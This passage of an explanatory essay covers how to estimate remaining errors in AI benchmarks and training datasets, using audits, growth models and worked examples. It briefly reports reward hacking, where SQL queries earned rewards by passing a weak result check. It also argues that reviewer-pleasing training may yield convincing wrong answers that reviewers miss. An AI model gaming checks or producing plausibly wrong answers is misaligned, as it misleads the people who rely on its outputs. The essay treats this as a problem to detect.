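The correction works much less well when errors are rare. If only 2 percent of a dataset were wrong, the same checker would flag about 10.5 percent of it, mostly false alarms. The formula would give the correct 2 percent if the team had measured *f* correctly as 9 percent. If the team had measured 10 percent instead, the estimate would be 0.7 percent, and at 11 percent it would be below zero.

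A team can't safely use a value of *s* measured on someone else's dataset, either. Zhou and colleagues also tested Jin and colleagues' AI reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model, and it caught 83 percent of the 166 errors in their collection. When Thinking Machines and its academic partners used that reviewer on BIRD's training set, it caught only 24.5 percent of the errors that people flagged. One likely reason is that 109 of the 166 errors were chosen because the old and revised queries return different results, which makes them easier to spot for a reviewer that runs queries. The experts on the training set may also have been stricter.

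The formula also cannot account for errors that the people doing the hand check missed. In Zhou and colleagues' study, two PhD students judged each item separately and agreed on 86 percent of them, and two professors settled the rest. The 37 percent is an estimate of how much these four people would have judged wrong if they had read the whole set.

The estimated share of wrong items in Mini-Dev after the November 2025 update, about 37 percent, is surprisingly high for a dataset that had just been reviewed. The BIRD team had already released corrections on 4 July 2025. For the November update, PhD students and industry engineers led a review that drew on a year of user feedback. The team changed 21 of the 68 wrong items that Zhou and colleagues had found in their random sample and left the other 47 as they were. If all 21 changes had fixed the errors and the team had broken nothing else,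 the share of wrong items should have fallen from 39 to about 27 percent. The estimates before and after the update are each uncertain by about six points, but a fall of only two points suggests that some of the repairs failed or introduced new errors.

### Errors among the hardest questions

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-written questions across many subjects. Its creators accepted only questions that leading AI models got wrong. Reviewers then rated the questions but didn't have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

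In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI models, and found that published research directly contradicted 29 percent of the stored answers, give or take 3.7 points. One question asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The stored answer is oganesson, an element with only five atoms ever made. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid and that published tables of the gases on Earth leave it out.

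Scale AI, one of the exam's creators, responded with a review of biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18 percent were flawed. Much of the difference from FutureHouse's estimate comes from the rule for counting a question as flawed. Scale AI calculated that if one dissenting expert were enough, its figure would rise to 25 percent, close to FutureHouse's range.

Selecting questions that models get wrong tends to collect ones whose stored answers are wrong, because a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the stored one is not. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) measured this effect on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, an image collection that people have relabeled twice. In all, 11.1 percent of the original labels were wrong. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 of Guo's main image classifiers failed on, 61 percent of the original labels were wrong.

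People who build hard test sets know about this risk but can underestimate it. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that a strong model kept getting wrong. Its creators removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7 percent of the remaining labels were still wrong. Guo found that 32 percent of the ImageNet-Hard images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. But careful selection can prevent the problem. ImageNet-A also started from a model's failures, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects, and its error rate is about 10 percent, no higher than ImageNet's.

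Errors in FrontierMath may have gone unnoticed in the same way, because scores alone don't distinguish a problem with a wrong stored answer from one that is too hard. As of October 2025, 43 percent of the problems remained unsolved by any model, and Epoch AI attributed at most 10 of those 43 percentage points to errors.

Disputed answers are a good place to look for errors, even after a clean-up. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-up of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems. A mathematician read every problem twice. The team edited 647, partly to fix formatting, and tagged 247 as unsuitable for automatic grading, for instance because they asked for a proof. The clean-up didn't cover wrong stored answers.

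Ballon and colleagues then had two AI graders mark the answers of one model, GPT-5, and examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders disagreed. Fourteen of these exposed errors in the dataset, including 11 wrong or incomplete answers. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* such that *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The stored answer lists four pairs but omits the pair 9 and 2, which qualifies because 17 divides 85. The 14 percent rate applies only to disputed answers, not to the whole dataset.

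### Systematic errors in RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. It is the standard dataset for training and testing document classifiers, and 320,000 of its pages are training data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a check of every page by hand, which is very rare. Seven student volunteers spent about two years on the check and found that 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. That figure includes pages that belong in no category and pages that fit more than one.

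The same research group had estimated the error rate in 2023 from a sample of 16,000 training pages. Counting pages with several valid labels, the estimate was 9.8 percent, while the full check of the training pages found 10.45 percent. The difference is larger than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people notice some errors only after seeing many similar pages. For example, press releases were labeled both "news article" and "presentation", and nobody noticed how the labels were divided until they had read many pages of each. The estimate was still close, unlike FrontierMath's, probably because a person with clear criteria can usually see whether a page is a letter, whereas few people can quickly see whether the answer to a research-level mathematics problem is wrong.

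Programs that search for wrong labels did not work well on RVL-CDIP. The usual method, confident learning, trains a model on the dataset and flags items for which the model gives a different label a much higher probability. This works if errors are rare and scattered, because the model learns mostly from correct labels. In RVL-CDIP, errors are common and tend to repeat the same confusion between categories. Reviewers relabeled 3,878 documents that had been labeled as letters, and 84 percent of them were memos. A model trained on such labels learns to classify many memos as letters, so the method misses these errors.

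Classifiers can learn a labeling error that is repeated across many pages. For example, some pages are placeholders that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The phrase "image not available" appears on 494 pages, and 375 of them are labeled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one classified all 54 such pages in the test portion as advertisements. None of the 54 belongs in any category, but a search for disagreements between the classifiers and the labels would flag only the 11 that have a different label.

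The original dataset came without definitions of its categories. Larson and Leach had to write their own and kept revising them as the students ran into new cases. Their 10.5 percent therefore comes from checking the labels against rules written after the labels were assigned.

### Corrections to training data

In *ReViSQL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) sampled 2,500 items from BIRD's training set and had SQL experts correct them in two to four rounds. They found at least one error in 61.1 percent of the items. The gold query was wrong in 52.1 percent, the question had a flaw in 26.2 percent, and the hint was wrong in 18.2 percent. Pourreza and Rafiei had earlier found errors in 18.2 percent of another subset, but they looked for only three kinds of mistake.

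The AI reviewer that helped the experts caught 24.5 percent of the errors, and 90.6 percent of its flags were correct. A team relying on it alone would have confirmed errors in perhaps 15 percent of the items and might have taken the high precision as a sign that the audit had gone well.

These errors changed what models learned. Many gold queries left out the word DISTINCT, which makes a database count each thing only once. Without it, a query that should count customers may count their orders instead. Models trained on this data tended to leave the word out too, and Zhu and colleagues attribute 23 percent of the failures in testing to this omission. A model they trained by the same method on the corrected items had 8.2 to 13.9 percent higher accuracy.

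Correcting the answers did not fix the reward check. It compares results on a single database, so a wrong query can pass by coincidence. In one example, the model had to find how much a customer spends on an average order, but its query averaged the prices of individual books. The results matched because each order in that database contains a single book. In a trial run, Thinking Machines found that 32.8 percent of the rewards went to queries that weren't equivalent to the correct one. Its engineers then added a second program that looks for a database on which the model's query and the correct one give different results, and penalized the attempt when the program found one.

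### Bursts, not a decline

The number of known errors in these datasets stays almost flat until somebody organizes an audit, then jumps. FrontierMath's count of known uncorrected errors rose from about six to 147 in eight months, much like the jump in Firefox's security fixes. None of these datasets has a record of errors turning up steadily and then becoming rarer.

Later audits have mostly found more errors than earlier ones, even when maintainers had corrected the dataset in between. The later auditors had better tools, used stricter definitions, or spent longer on each item. Humanity's Last Exam is an exception. Its later audit found fewer errors, mainly because it used a more lenient rule.

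Some of the jumps in these records come from how teams publish. Epoch AI collects errors as people find them and corrects them in batches, so all 147 problems in its June update have the same date, though the review had been going on for at least a month. Larson and Leach released two years of work at once. The discoveries may have come much more evenly over time than the corrections.

Even a daily log of the RVL-CDIP review would not have shown errors running out, because each batch the students checked was new to them. Each batch contained 1,000 pages from a single category, and the discovery rate would have depended on the category. A typical batch of resumes would have contained about 15 errors, and a batch of letters more than 300. The last batch would have had about as many errors as any other from its category.

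## Can a discovery curve be fitted to errors in approved training data?

Researchers have fitted growth models to several AI systems in operation, but nobody appears to have published a fit to errors found in approved training data. Self-driving cars have received the most attention, because companies that test them on California's roads must report disengagements and mileage.

*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the four-company study that Hong and colleagues reviewed, found falling disengagement rates at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) grouped the same 479 disengagements by month and were less sure that Waymo's rate had fallen.

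| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | Variance relative to Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.0 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.1 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 3.0 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.1 |

Only Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that a Poisson process would produce, which makes the standard error of its trend about 1.4 times as large as a Poisson model would give. Its rate fell by 2.1 percent a month, plus or minus about 3 percentage points, so it may not have improved.

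Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, tested growth models as forecasts on 528 Waymo disengagements from 51 months. After each disengagement, the models predicted how far the cars would drive before the next one. Goel–Okumoto's forecasts were too optimistic, as they had been in Abdel-Ghaly's tests on ordinary software, and Musa–Okumoto's had the least bias. Recalibration brought most of the forecasts closer together, at a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. Zhao and colleagues warn that a growth model can't reflect the effect of the latest software change until the next failure, so a good forecasting record is weak evidence about the newest version.

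Hong and colleagues, who worry that some errors in an AI algorithm may be impossible to remove, mention a remedy that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990. It adds a second Poisson process with a constant rate, *c*. If the declining part follows Goel and Okumoto, the discovery rate becomes

*ab* × e^(−*bt*) + *c*

and levels off at *c* however long testing lasts. A team can correct or delete any training item it knows to be wrong, so *c* should be zero for a dataset. Reviewers who wrongly flag a few correct items in every pass would produce the same pattern, though, so someone has to confirm each flag before it counts.

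Retraining a model also fixes errors less predictably than correcting a dataset does. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and others, who attacked an image classifier with altered pictures and fitted growth models to its mistakes as they retrained it. The growth models fit the mistakes better when they included measurements such as the mix of attacks, but the classifier's accuracy could fall and recover during retraining.

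### The nearest test on a fixed collection

The closest published test comes from document review. Lawyers and medical researchers often need to find a few relevant documents among many thousands. Software ranks the documents by how relevant they look, and people read from the top. To decide when to stop, they need to estimate how many relevant documents remain.

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, did this with a nonhomogeneous Poisson process. People read the first 2.5 percent of the ranking. The method then fits a declining curve to the rate at which relevant documents appear and extrapolates it over the rest of the ranking to estimate the total. If the readers have already found the target share of that total, they stop. Otherwise they read another 2.5 percent and the method refits the curve.

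The four curves they tried included the exponential, which is Goel and Okumoto's discovery rate. Tuning favored a hyperbolic curve that petroleum engineers use to forecast the output of wells. This is the discovery rate in Littlewood's model, written with different symbols, and it has Goel–Okumoto at one extreme and Musa–Okumoto at the other. Here too, allowing for a slower decline than the exponential seems to have helped.

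The tests used collections where the relevant documents were already known, including medical abstracts and the emails of a former governor of Florida. The method usually reached its target with less reading than rival methods. It failed worst on a collection from the bankrupt company Enron. For one request, most of the relevant documents were near the top of the ranking, but a long tail of others was further down. The fitted curve missed the tail, and the method stopped after the first 2.5 percent of the ranking.

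A rival method that used no curve was more reliable but required more reading. It draws documents at random until it has 30 relevant ones, then has people read down the ranking until they have reached all 30. If they had found fewer than 90 percent of the relevant documents, the chance that they had reached all 30 would be at most 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent.

The discovery rate fell in these tests because the software put likely documents first. People reading the same documents in random order would have found relevant ones at a steady rate, as happens when someone reads a dataset once. A team that wants a declining curve for its training data must therefore rank the items by how likely they are to be wrong or read them more than once. Ranking takes less work, but it puts errors that the program misclassifies as correct last, where the curve predicts that almost none remain. Repeated reading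 is safer, and the rest of this section assumes it.

### Where a dataset suits the model

A dataset fits some of the Goel–Okumoto assumptions better than software does. Once a team saves a numbered copy of a dataset, nobody can add errors to that copy, whereas Firefox's code kept changing.

Correcting one item rarely breaks another, because items don't depend on each other as the parts of a program do. A wrong answer also doesn't usually stop a reviewer from reading the next question, so errors seldom hide each other. A single item may contain two mistakes, so the team can count wrong items instead of mistakes. Corrections can be wrong too, as some of those to BIRD probably were, so someone should check them separately.

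### Effort without users

People find wrong training answers only by looking for them, so six months without a report may just mean that nobody read the data. The horizontal axis therefore has to measure how many items people have read. Hong and colleagues similarly suggest counting an AI algorithm's runs instead of calendar time. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, which sets up a public collection of AI failure records, note that time may mean little for systems such as chatbots. Few such records are public, partly because companies treat them as sensitive. Pan and colleagues add that published lists of AI incidents can't be used to calculate failure rates, because they don't record how much people used the systems. A list of corrected training items has the same flaw if it doesn't record how many items people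 read to find them.

### Errors with a common cause

One misread instruction can produce hundreds of wrong labels. Larson and Leach found the same confusions between undefined categories in the training, validation and test portions of RVL-CDIP. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats a label as a measurement and splits its error into parts due to the item, the labeler and the labeler's working conditions. Adding reviewers averages out individual mistakes, but not the error from a flawed instruction that they all follow.

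Errors with a shared cause distort a discovery curve because people tend to find them together. Suppose an instruction has produced 200 wrong labels. Nobody notices for weeks, then a reviewer spots the pattern and finds all 200 in an afternoon. The curve jumps and then flattens. In a growth model, the drop in the discovery rate would count as evidence that errors were running out, when it happened only because the team had finished finding the errors from one instruction.

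Recording the cause of each error lets the team count causes as well as items, and plot one curve for causes and another for unrelated errors. If the team keeps everything on one curve, it should at least widen the interval, as Pan and colleagues did for Waymo.

### Errors that have already survived a review

The errors in approved data are the ones reviewers missed, so they are harder to find than average. Suppose a batch starts with 800 plain errors, which a reviewer catches 90 percent of the time, and 200 subtle ones, which a reviewer catches 10 percent of the time.

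| Reading | Errors present | Errors found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before approval | 1,000 | 740 | 74% |
| First reread | 260 | 90 | 35% |
| Second reread | 170 | 23 | 14% |

A team that assumed its rereaders would catch 74 percent of the remaining errors, the same share the original reviewers caught, would expect about 32 to be left after the first reread, but 170 are left. Fitting a curve to the two rereads also gives too low an estimate. The two-count formula estimates about 121 errors at approval, which would leave 8 after the second reread, but 147 remain.

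Some researchers are more hopeful about rereading. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) uses a Poisson model in which the chance that an item is still mislabeled shrinks with each new attempt. In one example, it is close to zero by the third. The paper even argues that the same person can do the relabeling if a program chooses the items well. It also notes that real mistakes may be correlated. I think this problem is too common in approved data to ignore, because someone who misunderstood a question the first time will often misunderstand it again.

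*Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations* (2026) ran simple rules over a railway dataset that had already passed a manual inspection. The rules flagged 35,931 errors among 1.65 million annotations, or 2.2 percent, and for six types of error every flag proved correct. The rules checked only the annotation files, not the recordings, so they couldn't have detected a neatly drawn box around the wrong object.

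*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of crystal measurements that an AI model extracted from published papers. An automatic gate accepted about half of the 816 values. Of 112 accepted values from three papers, 30 were defective. Further rules, mainly about which values a crystal's symmetry allows, caught 21 of the 30. In both cases, a different kind of check found many errors that the first had let through. A curve fitted to the first check's findings could not have predicted those errors.

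### Changing standards and changing detectors

People also disagree about what counts as an error. The two relabelings of ImageNet put the share of wrong labels at 11.1 and 15.7 percent, and Guo found that they agree on only 86 percent of images about whether the original label is right. These figures imply that only about 6 percent of labels are wrong by both standards.

If a team adopts a stricter standard between passes, it will find "new" errors in items that were acceptable before. It should therefore write the standard down before the first pass and use it for every pass. If the standard has to change, the team can apply the new one to its earlier findings, but it must also reread the items that passed under the old one.

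A team that switches its detector to a better AI model halfway through also needs a new curve, for the reasons Firefox's record illustrates.

The problem is harder when an AI model wrote the answers after being rewarded in training for pleasing the same reviewers. That training discourages mistakes the reviewers notice but not those they overlook, and it may reward wrong answers that look convincing. A larger share of the errors may therefore be ones the reviewers can't find. Suppose a dataset written before this training contains 200 errors, of which the reviewers can find 150, and one written afterward also contains 200, of which they can find only 40. The discovery curve would level off at 40 instead of 150, so the data would look much better even though it had just as many errors. Nobody seems to have measured this effect on a discovery curve, but it is a good reason to check such data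 with a method that wasn't used in the model's training.

### What to record

None of these problems rules out a useful estimate, but a team can deal with them only if it keeps the right records from the start.

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The frozen version of the dataset | New or edited items would change the total during the count |
| A random reading order for each pass | Reading suspicious items first makes the rate fall even if many errors remain |
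| Effort, including items read without finding an error | The curve needs it for its horizontal axis |
| The detector: the person or model version, and its instructions | A different detector needs a separate curve |
| The type and cause of each error | Linked errors make the estimate less certain |
| Every repeat finding | Repeats show whether later reviewers looked as hard |
| A forecast written down before each new pass | The new count can then test it |

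Repeat findings are the easiest to lose, because later reviewers can't find an error again if the team corrects it immediately. The team should keep corrections in a separate list, give every reviewer the frozen copy with its mistakes intact, and hide earlier findings from them. It can apply all the corrections after the last pass, or train on a corrected copy in the meantime.

Random assignment matters for reviewers as well as items. If one reviewer always gets the chemistry questions, a fall in chemistry errors may only reflect that person's habits. Chung and colleagues gave each worker a random subset of the records and found that this added little work.

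Manoj and colleagues recommend classifying errors by the signs they leave in the data, because those signs determine which detector can find them. A misplaced decimal point may produce a value that violates a physical law, while a correct number attached to the wrong material may only show up when someone compares it with the source paper. A team that records error types this way can see which ones its reviewers never report.

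Before relying on a growth model, a team could test it on data whose errors are already known. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) uses such data to evaluate programs that look for wrong labels, measuring what share of the wrong labels remains after a given amount of checking. The team could, for example, have reviewers make three passes over part of RVL-CDIP without seeing the corrected labels, and then compare its estimate of the remaining errors with the corrections that Larson and Leach made.

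### Three passes over 20,000 items

Suppose a team freezes 20,000 approved items and has equally careful reviewers read all of them three times. The reviewers find 300 errors in the first pass, 180 new ones in the second and 108 new ones in the third.

| Pass | New errors | Repeat findings expected | Distinct errors so far | Estimated left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 | no estimate yet |
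| 2 | 180 | 120 | 480 | 270 |
| 3 | 108 | 192 | 588 | 162 |

Each count is 60 percent of the one before, so each pass finds 40 percent of the errors that remain. If 300 is 40 percent of the total, there were 750 findable errors. The reviewers have found 588, which leaves 162, or 0.8 percent of the items. The 95 percent interval for the number left is about 110 to 250.

After two passes, the model would have predicted 108 new errors in the third, with a likely range of about 70 to 150. The prediction matches the actual count exactly because the example is invented, but even an exact match in real data would be weak evidence for the model, since Littlewood's model with *α* = 1 would have predicted a similar number, 120. Fitted to all three counts, Littlewood's model estimates that about 520 findable errors are left, and the counts are only 1.25 times as probable under Goel–Okumoto as under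 Littlewood's model.

The repeat findings can separate the two models much better. This table shows how many errors should turn up in one, two or all three passes.

| Passes in which an error turned up | Goel–Okumoto | Littlewood |
|---|---|---|
| One | 324 | 337 |
| Two | 216 | 183 |
| Three | 48 | 68 |
| None (still unfound) | 162 | about 520 |

If some errors are much easier to find than others, more errors are ones that turn up every time. A log that matched the Goel–Okumoto column would be hundreds of times as probable under that model as under Littlewood's. But a log of repeats can't reveal errors that these reviewers have no chance of finding.

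Repeats also help show whether the reviewers kept up their effort. If the second group searches as carefully as the first, it should find about 300 errors, of which 180 are new and 120 are repeats. If it finds 180 new errors but only 60 repeats, it probably searched less carefully, which would explain part of the fall in new errors from 300 to 180. The capture–recapture formula would then give a total of 300 × 240 ÷ 60 = 1,200 errors instead of 750.

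False alarms would have the opposite effect, making the curve's estimate too high. If reviewers wrongly flagged 20 correct items in each pass and nobody checked the flags, the counts would be 320, 200 and 128. The estimated number left would rise from 162 to about 218, even though reviewers wrongly flagged only one item in a thousand per pass.

### A stronger checker finds more

The team now corrects the 588 errors and gives a stronger checker a random 1,000 of the 20,000 items. The checker finds 40 errors, and the team confirms all of them. That is 4 percent of the sample, which implies about 800 errors in the whole dataset, with a 95 percent interval of about 570 to 1,080.

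If only 162 errors were left, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 8. Even if 250 were left, the top of the first interval, the sample would contain only 12 or 13, so finding 40 by chance is very unlikely.

That comparison assumes reviewers find errors independently. If the errors came in linked groups of ten that reviewers found or missed together, the interval for the number left after three passes would widen to about 50–790 and overlap the stronger checker's interval. The team should therefore check its record of causes before drawing conclusions.

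Otherwise, the most likely explanation is that the stronger checker can find errors that the reviewers almost never find. The curve's total of 750 excludes these errors because *a* counts only the errors that a given review method would eventually find. The checker may also be applying a stricter standard. To find out, the team can show the original reviewers the 40 errors with an explanation of each. If the reviewers agree that an answer is wrong, they had missed the error, but if they still think it is acceptable, their standard differs from the checker's.

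The figure of 162 is an estimate of how many more errors the same reviewers would find if they kept making passes. A fourth pass should find about 65, or one for every 310 items read. If the team wants to know whether the data is good enough to train on, 800 is the better figure. It also suggests having the stronger checker read the remaining 19,000 items, where it should find about 760 more errors at its rate of one in every 25 items.

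Even 800 is probably too low, because the stronger checker will miss some errors too. The team can test the checker on the original versions of its 588 corrected items. If the checker catches 80 percent of those errors, the estimate rises from 800 to 1,000. Known errors, like planted ones, may be easier to find than the rest, and if so, the true number is higher still.
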